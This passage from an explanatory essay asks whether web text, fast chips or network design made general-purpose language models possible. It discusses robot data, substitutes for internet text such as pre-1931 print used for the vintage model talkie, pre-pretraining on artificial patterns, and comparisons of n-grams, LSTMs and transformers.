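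Goldberg, who organised the debate, defends what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. An engineer divides the problem into parts. One program might locate a parcel, another calculate the joint angles that would bring the gripper to it, and a third plan a path that avoids the shelf. Engineers can test each part separately, replace it when a better one appears, and often guarantee that it will work. They can do none of this with a single network. Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument that learning from data will eventually outperform this approach, and disagrees only about how soon.

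He proposes using engineering to get robots into paid work, and letting that work produce the data. Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorting machines both combine learning with conventional methods, and human operators help when the taxis or machines get stuck. Ambi's 22 years of data cover more than 100 million parcels, or about 520 an hour. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, so they succeed over 99% of the time.

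GEN-1 reached a similar success rate on its best tasks without a separately engineered program for each step. At 12 seconds a box and a 1% failure rate, it would fail on about three boxes an hour. Ambi's record is far stronger because it comes from years of commercial work instead of a few hundred repetitions. But Generalist needs only about an hour of robot data for a new task, and it has used wearable devices to collect varied recordings without first having a robot good enough to sell. This weakens Goldberg's argument that engineering is the fastest way to get data, but not his argument for engineering when a customer needs reliability now.

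Customers also have to adapt a general model to their own machines. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that such models greatly reduce the data needed for a new task, but that adapting them still takes computing power and complicated data processing. The company has made some progress with robots that are new to its models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's model π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones.

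Pertsch expects the price of robot data to fall rapidly once robots can earn money while they record it. Robot data would then be a by-product of other work, as web text was when OpenAI collected it for GPT-3. But Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Understanding AI that a robot has to be useful before anyone will pay for its work, and that making it useful probably takes a lot of data.

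## Could any other body of data have taken the internet's place?

Web text was cheap because people had already written it for their own reasons. By 2020, libraries had also collected millions of books, laboratories had stored large numbers of DNA sequences, and online shops had logged every click, all for their own purposes. A neural network can learn to predict any of these records because computers store them all as strings of symbols.

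### Four tests for a substitute

A substitute would need to be large, and the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 are a reasonable minimum. It would also need to be cheap and cover a wide range of human skills, since a network trained on a narrow record would become good at only one thing. It would help if the record contained examples of the behaviour people want from a machine, such as forum answers, rather than measurements of something else, such as the weather.

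| Record | Amount | Price | Range of human skills | Is it the behaviour wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books and newspapers | About 11 trillion tokens in books alone | About $30 to scan a book | Very wide | Yes |
| Recorded speech | Enough, mostly online | Free to copy, expensive to process | Wide | Yes, for conversation |
| Software code | About a trillion tokens | Free where programmers share it | Narrow | Yes |
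| Genomes | Trillions of DNA letters | Free in public databases | None | No |
| Scientific measurements | More than enough | Often free, though the instruments are expensive | Almost none | No |
| Click logs | More than enough | A by-product, but private | Narrow | Rarely |
| Driving logs | Potentially enormous | A by-product, but private | One skill | Yes |

The figure for books is rough. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. At 70,000 words each, they would contain about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens.

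### Genomes, measurements and logs

Biologists have already tried next-token prediction on DNA at the scale of a large language model. In 2025, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, about 30 times the number of tokens used to train GPT-3. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and write plausible stretches of new DNA. It can't translate a sentence or plan a meal, because DNA records which organisms survived and contains nothing about what people know.

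Measurements have the same problem. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records and often forecasts the next ten days better than the leading conventional system, but it only forecasts weather. The network that learned to predict planets' orbits did so without finding a sensible law of gravity, which suggests that even the science is hard to recover from measurements alone. Scientists record their explanations of measurements as text, in papers and textbooks.

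Click logs record human behaviour. In 2024 Meta described a recommendation system with 1.5 trillion weights, over eight times as many as GPT-3, that predicts a user's next action from earlier ones. Its predictions kept improving as Meta used more computation, much as a language model's do, and this made it a better recommendation system. A click shows which of several options somebody chose but not why, so a network can learn only a limited amount from clicks about anything except taste.

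A network that imitated driving logs perfectly would only be able to drive. The logs do have an advantage over most video, because they record the steering and pedals along with the view of the road. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so the supply could be huge if every car kept a log.

### Speech and code

Recorded speech could have replaced web text, since people talk about nearly everything they write about. Reading GPT-3's training text aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 27 million hours. YouTube's users have for years uploaded around 500 hours of video a minute, or about 260 million hours a year. If a tenth of that is talk, one year of uploads contains about enough words. But YouTube is part of the internet, so the training data would still have come from there.

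Learning from speech takes much more computation than learning from text. A second of speech contains about three text tokens, but speech models commonly divide it into 25 or more units, which also carry the speaker's accent and the noise in the room. *GSLM2* (2026), a system for modelling language from sound, was tested partly on whether it scores real words above made-up ones and grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones, whereas GPT-3 was tested on translation and quiz questions.

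Speech models also do better with text. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that they do worse if they start from random weights instead of a network pretrained on text, or if they train without text mixed in with the speech. In models that had both the pretraining and the mixed-in text, the researchers could read an implicit transcript from the internal activity, which suggests that these models partly work by turning speech into text. A developer could transcribe the recordings first, but cheap and accurate transcription arrived only in 2022 with OpenAI's Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings paired with transcripts from the internet.

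Code needs no conversion, and by 2024 the largest open collection of public code had about 900 billion tokens, three times GPT-3's training set. A network trained only on code would probably program well, and it would pick up some knowledge of tax, chess and physics from programs that deal with them. Much of that knowledge would come from comments and variable names, which are ordinary human language. But code includes little of the other writing people do, such as letters of condolence or arguments about rent. Programmers also shared most of this code over the internet, and without the internet most of it would have stayed on their employers' computers.

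### A model that has read only old print

Print does best on the four tests because it covers law, medicine, cookery and gossip in words that a network can copy directly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that comes close to testing print as a substitute for the internet. Talkie is a vintage language model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose 1931 because American copyright has expired on earlier works. Talkie had nearly as much text as GPT-3, but its training took only about a fifteenth of the computation because its network is much smaller.

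The researchers also trained a twin model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's page of released models, says the twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation. The difference between the two should therefore come mainly from the text.

Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but the two performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. The clearest difference was in knowledge. The gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense to anyone in 1930. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

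For programming, they used HumanEval, a set of short problems in the modern language Python. They gave each model a few working programs as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains code, but they improved slowly as the researchers increased the training computation. Each of their correct answers was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts a model could also make a one-character change by luck.

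The programmer Simon Willison had less success. In his blog post *Introducing talkie* (2026), he recounts asking the model for an SVG, a picture written as code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. He got the reply that somebody had made one in 1860.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also compares talkie with other models. The team trained its own vintage model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage from four options, so guessing scores 25%. They kept only the passages about fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had a modern language model rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s.

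| Model | Weights | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.6 billion | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 66.2% | 54.0% |

On test questions with modern wording, talkie scores only slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, which has about an eighth as many weights. It nearly matches Qwen3-4B when the questions are rewritten in older wording. Standard tests understate how good print is as training data, because their wording is unfamiliar to a model trained only on old books. The comparison isn't exact, since the rewritten questions may be harder or easier in other ways.

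Familiar wording doesn't solve every problem, though. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting. But it struggled even to fill in missing text, a task on which recent reasoning models scored over 90%.

### Libraries without a web

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text came from paper. Software had to recognise the letters in scanned pages, and such software makes many mistakes. In a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4" and "everything" becomes "everytliinff".

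To measure how much scanning errors hurt training, researchers trained models on different transcriptions of the same set of old texts, using the same amount of computation. On average across 63 tests, text from conventional recognition software gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcriptions. Simple rules that find and remove common errors raised this to about 70%. If a token at 30% efficiency is equivalent to 30% of a clean token, 260 billion scanned tokens are equivalent to about 78 billion clean ones before this treatment and about 180 billion after it. The rules take almost no computation to run, so bad scans alone would not have stopped people in a world with libraries but no web from trying to build something like GPT-3.

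Scanning would have been a larger obstacle. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has charged about ten cents a page, which is $30 for a 300-page book. GPT-3's training text would fill about 3.4 million books of 70,000 words, so scanning that many would have cost about $100 million. That is a fifth of what Kandpal and Raffel's low-paid typists would have charged to write the same amount, but still a lot to spend on an unproven idea.

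Nearly all of TypewriterLM's text came from a dataset of 242 billion tokens that Harvard's library released from its books. Google had already scanned those books for a project to let people search the world's libraries online. Without a web, there would have been much less reason to scan them.

Print could also have done more by 2020 than Talkie suggests. Libraries by then had another ninety years of books and newspapers, including programming manuals and modern medical textbooks. Publishers had typeset the recent books on computers, so clean files existed for many of them. A model trained on all of this would have been as up to date as its newest books, and its training data would have included code. But the files belonged to thousands of publishers, and a laboratory would have had to license them or buy the books and scan them. Even a complete library would have had fewer of the failed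 attempts that people post on forums.

Few languages have enough old print. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, a little over 1% of GPT-3's training text. Researchers have also built a vintage model of classical Chinese, *Lüshi-1840* (2026). Models for languages with too little print would probably also have had to train on English or German print, just as modern ones train on text from the English web.

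Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and that this should be enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. The amount is plausibly enough, since even at 70% efficiency, a trillion scanned tokens would be equivalent to more than twice GPT-3's training set. But the first ChatGPT could also write useful programs, and nothing in talkie's results suggests that more pre-1931 text would teach a model to do that.

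A larger model would be a better test than the estimate. The researchers hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, but in mid-September the project's page still listed it as a next step.

### Leaks from the future

Later text can get into an old corpus through new editions and wrong dates in library catalogues. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. The researchers trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but their model, talkie, can still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

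Luo and colleagues measured how much later information had leaked into vintage models by asking them about historical events. For 1,025 events from after 1930, talkie's chat version never gave both the right year and a correct account, and it gave a correct account without the right year for 0.9%. For events before its cutoff, it got both right 34.5% of the time. The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and other series that the catalogue had dated by their first volume, which is how information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into a model with a 1913 cutoff. The test covers only famous events, and later attitudes or vocabulary would be harder to detect. Still, so little leakage is unlikely to explain why talkie matches a web model on language and arithmetic.

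Modern AI had a more direct influence on the chat version. The researchers first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its answers during reinforcement learning, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, an earlier, smaller version had started answering in lists, like a modern web article.

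The web twin is a base model, so this later training shouldn't affect the comparison with it. It could affect the test on historical events, where talkie's base version got 2.9% fully right and its chat version got 34.5%. Most of that improvement probably comes from learning to answer questions, since a base model may simply continue the page, but nobody can rule out that Claude supplied some of it. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only training answers made of words from a historical source passage, apart from common function words and small corrections. The resulting model got 6.2% fully right, though it is also smaller than talkie and was trained on much less text.

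### Does the data need any human content?

Speech, code and print all contain human language. Several studies have tested whether a network needs human content at all by training it first on artificial patterns and then on ordinary text. Researchers call the first stage pre-pretraining.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets. In one artificial language, brackets of different types have to be nested, as in `([{}])`. In another, every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, but the pairs can cross, as in `([{])}`. To predict either, a network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader of "The keys to the cabinet" has to remember the keys.

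A small network that was trained briefly on crossing brackets and then on 665 million tokens of web text reached a lower loss than one trained only on the text, even when the text-only network spent the extra steps on more text. Starting with random strings made the loss worse, so the benefit came from the brackets' structure and not from the additional training, though too many brackets also did harm.

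The researchers measured the saving by asking how much text the brackets could replace. Suppose 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text reach the same loss as 10,000 steps on text alone. Each step on brackets has then replaced

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 6{,}000}{500} = 8$$

steps on text, and the total amount of training has fallen by 35%. For a network with a billion weights and about 1.6 billion tokens of text, the measured saving was 33%.

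Strings of brackets all follow the same few rules. In a 2025 study, Peter Bloem trained models on more varied patterns, which he produced by passing data through networks with random weights, in effect random programs. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* that the models then learned faster when he fine-tuned them on real data.

Lee's team used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a local rule. Their grids had 12 by 12 cells, each in one of 10 states. A tiny network with random weights computed each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers drew a new rule for every sequence and used gzip compression to find and discard sequences that were too regular. They then cut each grid into blocks of four cells, and each of the $10^4$ possible block patterns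 became one token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, a model has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier grids and apply it.

Lee and colleagues first trained a network on 164 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, then on ordinary text. Compared with training on text alone, this lowered the final perplexity of their largest model, which had three billion weights, by about 6% and let it reach the text-only model's final loss 1.6 times as fast. The patterns even helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network that starts on text first learns shallow regularities such as common word pairs. Cellular automata offer no such shortcuts, so the network has to learn to infer a rule from context right away.

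The models seem to carry over mostly a way of using context. When the researchers reset parts of the network between the two stages, the benefit shrank most if they reset the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens. On general web text, the model did better when they also reset the layers thought to store more specific patterns. The trained networks had 22 times as many components that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps a model repeat or continue a pattern. Hu's team likewise found that attention components their model had developed for brackets remained important for its grammar.

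The best patterns also depended on the text that followed. Automata that gzip compresses to between 30% and 40% of their size helped most with code, which compresses to about 32%. Less regular automata helped most with web text, which is harder to compress.

The effect on reasoning was small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. HumanEval scores showed no reliable improvement.

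Both methods still need a great deal of human text. Lee's largest model needed about 61 billion tokens, all but 164 million of them text, to match ordinary training on 98 billion. The researchers also reset the layers that connect the network to its vocabulary, so it had to learn every word from the text. In both studies, artificial patterns replaced at most about a third of the text, and neither study used as much training text as GPT-3 did.

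Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most of the training on artificial data and add a small, carefully chosen body of human writing to teach meaning. They leave open whether that can work. More pattern data doesn't always help. With 10 or 15 states per cell, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount, while with two states it kept growing over the range they tested. Even with an ideal set of patterns, the network would still have to learn facts such as the capital of Mongolia or the number of witnesses a will needs from something people had written or said.

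## Was it the text, or the machines and methods that could use it?

Nobody has found a full substitute for human text, but that doesn't show that text was the main cause of general AI. While the web was growing, chips became far faster and researchers invented better neural networks. The lack of any one of these could have been what delayed general AI.

In a 2025 essay, AI researcher Kevin Lu argued that the internet made scaling possible, rather than the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. Internet text was abundant and diverse, with material at every level of difficulty, so a network that had learned the easy parts always had something harder to learn. It also covered things people care about, so a model that learned it was useful to them. Lu thinks other network designs could have reached similar performance on the same text.

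Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* extends this argument to the whole field. The four breakthroughs it identifies are image recognition, language models, training on human ratings and reasoning models. Each was the first large-scale use of a new source of data, while the basic methods had arguably existed since the 1990s.

The opposing view is that the text already existed, and general AI came only once machines and methods could use it. Karpathy recalls that around 2011 a computer ten times as large would have helped him little, because progress seemed to depend on better algorithms. GPT-3 convinced him that this had changed, since a larger model of the same kind did better at many practical tasks. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, credits the field's progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it.

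### Two trillion tokens in 2007

In 2007, thirteen years before GPT-3, Google researchers trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the 300 billion used to train GPT-3 (Brants, Popat and colleagues, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*). The largest model stored counts for 300 billion short sequences of words, more entries than GPT-3 has weights. It helped a translation program choose the most natural English sentence from several candidates, but it had nothing like GPT-3's general competence.

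The model was a table of n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. To predict a word, it divides one count by another:

$$P(\text{river} \mid \text{crossed the}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{crossed the river})}{\text{count}(\text{crossed the})}.$$

If "crossed the" appears 1,000 times in the training text and "crossed the river" 40 times, the estimated probability that "river" comes next is 4%. But if the text doesn't contain "the ferry crossed the fjord", that sequence has a count of zero, however often ferries and fjords appear elsewhere. The 2008 patent application by Brants and colleagues describes the usual remedy, called backoff. The program drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence, and reduces the result by a penalty. It may have to do this several times, which removes "ferry" from the sequence it uses to estimate the probability.

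Adding text improves the table only slowly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences of five tokens, and a text of 2 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 150 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but people write sensible new ones all the time. The deeper problem is that the table treats "ferry" and "boat" as unrelated symbols, so a million sentences about boats do nothing to improve its predictions about ferries.

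*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested a much stronger form of prediction from word counts. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens so that a program could look up sequences of any length. For each prediction, the program finds the longest ending of the passage that also occurs in the training text and counts what came next. They tested this on human-written documents, using 360 billion tokens of training text with the test documents removed. Sequences of five tokens gave the right next token a probability above one half only 29% of the time, while sequences of unlimited length raised this to 47%.

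That is a good result for a method that doesn't use the meanings of words. The program was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus" and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at recalling facts, such as whose name should come next. In about half of cases, the longest match was no more than six tokens, too short to show what a passage was about. The counts did add information that the neural networks lacked, since combining the two lowered the networks' perplexity by up to 73%. But counting produced a useful supplement to a language model, whereas neural networks trained on similar amounts of text became generally competent.

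### From word counts to GPT-3

In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a neural network that represented each word as a list of numbers and adjusted those numbers during training. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "ferry" and "boat", ended up with similar lists, so the network could apply what it learned about one to the other. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) includes these distributed representations among the core ideas behind today's models.

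The method was very slow on the computers of the time. Bengio's team needed about three weeks on 40 processors to go through 14 million words of news five times. At that speed, one pass through the text that Brants and colleagues at Google used would have taken about 1,600 years, so they had good reason to count words instead.

By 2017 graphics chips had made it practical to train a neural network on billions of words. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates a summary of it at every step. Here the summary was a list of 4,096 numbers, which the network used to predict the next character.

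One of those numbers tracked whether the review was favourable. That number alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 numbers. When the researchers fixed it at a high or low value, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) records the team's surprise that the network had learned the concept of sentiment from predicting characters.

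The network performed much worse on text unlike the product reviews it was trained on. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, a classifier that used its summary improved by little more than a percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. A simple classifier based on counts of common phrases did slightly better. Radford and colleagues thought both the text and the method were limiting the network. They suggested that product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere, and that the network gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. OpenAI proposed trying broader text and a network that could retain more information.

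OpenAI changed both over the next three years. In 2017, Google researchers had introduced the transformer, which keeps a separate record for each earlier token instead of compressing everything into a running summary. Its attention layers compare each token with the earlier ones and take information from those that seem relevant.

A transformer can also train on every position of a known text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to update its summary one token at a time. Much of prediction's speed advantage over trial and error therefore depended on having a suitable network.

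| Model | Network | Training text | Computation | What it newly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (2017) | Recurrent, about 80 million weights | About 9.5 billion tokens of product reviews | About $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations | Learned a concept nobody had labelled |
| GPT-1 (2018) | Transformer, 117 million weights | About a billion tokens of unpublished books | About $8 \times 10^{19}$ | Beat specialised systems on 9 of 12 language tests after further training on each |
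| GPT-2 (2019) | Transformer, 1.5 billion weights | About 9 billion tokens of web pages | Not published | Wrote coherent pages and attempted tasks without further training |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Transformer, 175 billion weights | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | About $3 \times 10^{23}$ | Learned tasks from examples in its input |

The figure for the sentiment neuron assumes six operations per weight for each character. The GPT-3 figure is converted from the 3,640 petaflop/s-days given in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

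The sentiment neuron's network and GPT-2 learned from nearly the same amount of text. GPT-2's text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for, so it covered almost anything people found interesting. GPT-2 could attempt to summarize a news article or translate from French, while the earlier network had learned little beyond reviews. This fits Lu's claim that diversity matters. But GPT-2 also had a better type of network and nearly 20 times as many weights, so we can't tell from the history alone which change helped most.

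### Would another kind of network have worked?

Researchers can separate the effect of the network from the effect of the text by training different networks on the same text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in their 2020 study of scaling laws, comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before them. An LSTM predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as a transformer did. But it stopped benefiting from more context after about 100 tokens, while the transformer kept improving through the whole passage. Text has structure that extends over many pages, so an LSTM misses much of it.

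*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that LSTMs' disadvantage relative to transformers grows with scale. Among models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 made much less difference, and their benefit did not grow with scale.

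The researchers then extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, an LSTM would be about 350 times less efficient than even an early transformer, meaning it would do only as well as one trained with about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, half of what GPT-1 took. If that is right, an LSTM trained on GPT-3's text in 2023 could still have been only at GPT-1's level.

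That is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, at least five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Transformers have had years of careful tuning, but Gundlach and colleagues found few earlier studies of how to scale an LSTM, and they say that better settings might narrow the gap. Still, the gap was already widening within the range they measured, which is fairly strong evidence that LSTMs as they existed in 2017 would have been a much slower route.

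Lu's claim holds up better for newer designs. Hazy Research's *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* (2023) describes Hyena, a network that can succeed on language without attention. Freethink reports that researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, which also keeps a running summary but can train on many positions at once. After hundreds of changes, it performed about as well as a comparable transformer trained on the same data. Gwern expected in 2022 that attention might prove unnecessary in very large networks, but added in 2025 that simpler networks made only of plain layers had remained clearly inferior.

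The transformer was therefore probably not the only design that could have worked. But its successful competitors share its main advantages over an LSTM, which are that it makes good use of long passages and trains on them efficiently. Researchers also developed these competitors after the transformer had shown what a network with those advantages could do with web text. It is much easier to spend a year adjusting a new design when researchers already know what result to aim for.

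Freethink goes further and concludes from the state-space model that a body of text may set an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. There must be some limit, but two designs that perform equally well don't show where it is, because both may fall far short of it. Word counts and transformers get very different results from similar text, and a person gets far more from a book than either does.

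### When better methods are really better data

Data may have mattered more after the transformer became standard. Researchers often measure progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and have usually called this reduction algorithmic progress. Epoch AI notes that this label is probably misleading. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs, so new algorithms alone probably didn't make training vastly more efficient. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the improvement came from better data.

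Patel and Han tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different text collections aren't comparable. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so the better text also helped the older recipe.

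This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who credit the change from LSTMs to transformers with 72% of the efficiency gains they could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their analysis starts in 2012 and doesn't test different datasets, while Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The studies are compatible if transformers brought the largest gain at first and better text brought most of the later gains.

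The factor of 12 is an uncertain guide to large models. A small network has limited capacity, so it gains a lot when developers remove bad text, whereas a large network can learn from good and bad text together. Patel and Han add that a better recipe may be valuable mainly because it lets developers train a very large network without the training breaking down. In another comparison, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the best new one saved a factor of ten.

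Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that included scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on narrower text from Reddit links. This may not count against Lu, because the benchmarks consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, for which patents are not much help. A test with a wider range of tasks might well have favoured the Pile.

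It is also unclear whether better text counts as data or method, because people wrote it but developers needed a good method to find it. Most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from Common Crawl, which anyone could have downloaded in 2019. The 2025 collection was better largely because its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

### Children need far less text

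By about the age of 13, a child has usually heard or read fewer than 100 million words. Compared with that child's total, GPT-3's training text had 2,400 times as many words (about 240 billion), and Llama 3's had 120,000 times as many. The largest training set published in 2026 is nearly a million times larger than the 30 million words a five-year-old may have heard. The child can't do what these models can, but does learn to speak fluently, follow a story and understand a joke. The need for trillions of words therefore comes from present methods, not from intelligence itself.

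In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more efficient in this sense. He thinks developers have mostly given models more and better data.

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, including transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round, reported that the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered standard language tasks and grammar, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. This suggests that a network can learn much of the structure of English from about as many words as a child hears.

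Unlike children, who hear most conversations once, the winning models went through the same text hundreds of times. In the 2024 round, models that used more computation tended to do better, so some of the success came from replacing text with computation. The models also could not have become generally competent, because 100 million words of conversation and stories contain very little law or chemistry.

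Many of the 2023 teams tried ordering the text from easy to hard, and most of them gained little or nothing. This doesn't refute Lu, because he is concerned with whether the text includes every level of difficulty. It does suggest that a network can learn from easy to hard without sorted text. Easy regularities appear in nearly every passage, so the network learns them first whatever order the documents come in.

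A common reply is that children aren't really learning from so few words, because evolution has prepared them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. That is less than a four-hundredth of the size of GPT-3's weights, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. Evolution could have supplied a very good way of learning language, and perhaps some expectations about objects and people, but not English or facts about recent inventions.

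Children also see, touch and ask questions. A child who hears "the cup is on the table" can usually look at the cup, which rules out many wrong guesses about what the words mean. Seeing probably helps, but blind children learn to talk without it. Adding pictures has not easily made models more efficient either. In the 2024 BabyLM round, teams could train on images as well as text, but none that did so beat the organisers' baseline models.

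Another reason language models need more text than people is that they learn more. An adult reading for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would cover about 550 million words in 50 years. That is a tiny fraction of Llama 3's training text, but no adult can answer questions about Mongolian history, Python and contract law in dozens of languages. A model needs some of its text for that breadth and the rest because it learns slowly, but nobody has measured how much of the text each accounts for.

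*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* also argues that the comparison measures the wrong kind of learning. Pretraining is extremely inefficient, but developers do it once. Afterwards, GPT-3 could use a made-up word correctly from a single definition, about as quickly as a child could. This is a good defence of the finished models, but it doesn't help a developer who has too little text to build one, because a model can learn this quickly only after pretraining.

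### Which inputs were necessary

Today's methods needed fast chips as well as text. The fastest supercomputer of late 2007, BlueGene/L, could do about 478 trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3 on it would have taken over 20 years, even if Google's researchers had known how to build the model then. The four chips that trained the sentiment neuron model in a month would have needed about 1,400 years to train GPT-3.

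In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to divide the credit for particular advances. They attributed 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to a larger network, 21% to more efficient methods and none to more text. The division is rough, since the transformer made larger networks easier to train and so deserves some of the credit for their size.

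But chips and methods weren't enough without suitable data. Three years before GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero used about half as much computation and learned only Go. Robotics researchers could use the same chips, and later the same transformers, but they had very few recordings to train on.

Lu and his opponents are largely making different comparisons. Trillions of tokens were available throughout the period from 2007 to 2020, while the machines and methods changed, so a comparison across those years gives most of the credit to chips and neural networks. Comparing text with video and robotics in 2020 gives most of the credit to text, because the machines and methods were much the same and the data differed. This second comparison also explains why text came before the alternatives, so Lu is right about what made language special, though he probably understates how much the network mattered.

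GPT-3 shows which inputs were enough together: a few hundred billion tokens of varied human writing, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and a network that could generalise between similar words and use long passages. It needed no new theory of intelligence, body or simulated world. The text had to be broad, but OpenAI used only a small part of the internet. The network probably didn't have to be a transformer, as long as it had these abilities.

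Without the transformer, researchers might have reached general AI some years later with a state-space model or something similar. Slower chips would also have delayed them. A method that learns as efficiently as people do would have made a larger difference. The 550 million words that a keen reader gets through in a lifetime would fill fewer than 8,000 novels, so a town library could have supplied the training text and the internet would have mattered much less. Nobody has yet found such a method, which is why the first developers of general AI needed so much text and found the internet so useful.

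## Can AI go beyond the supply of human text?

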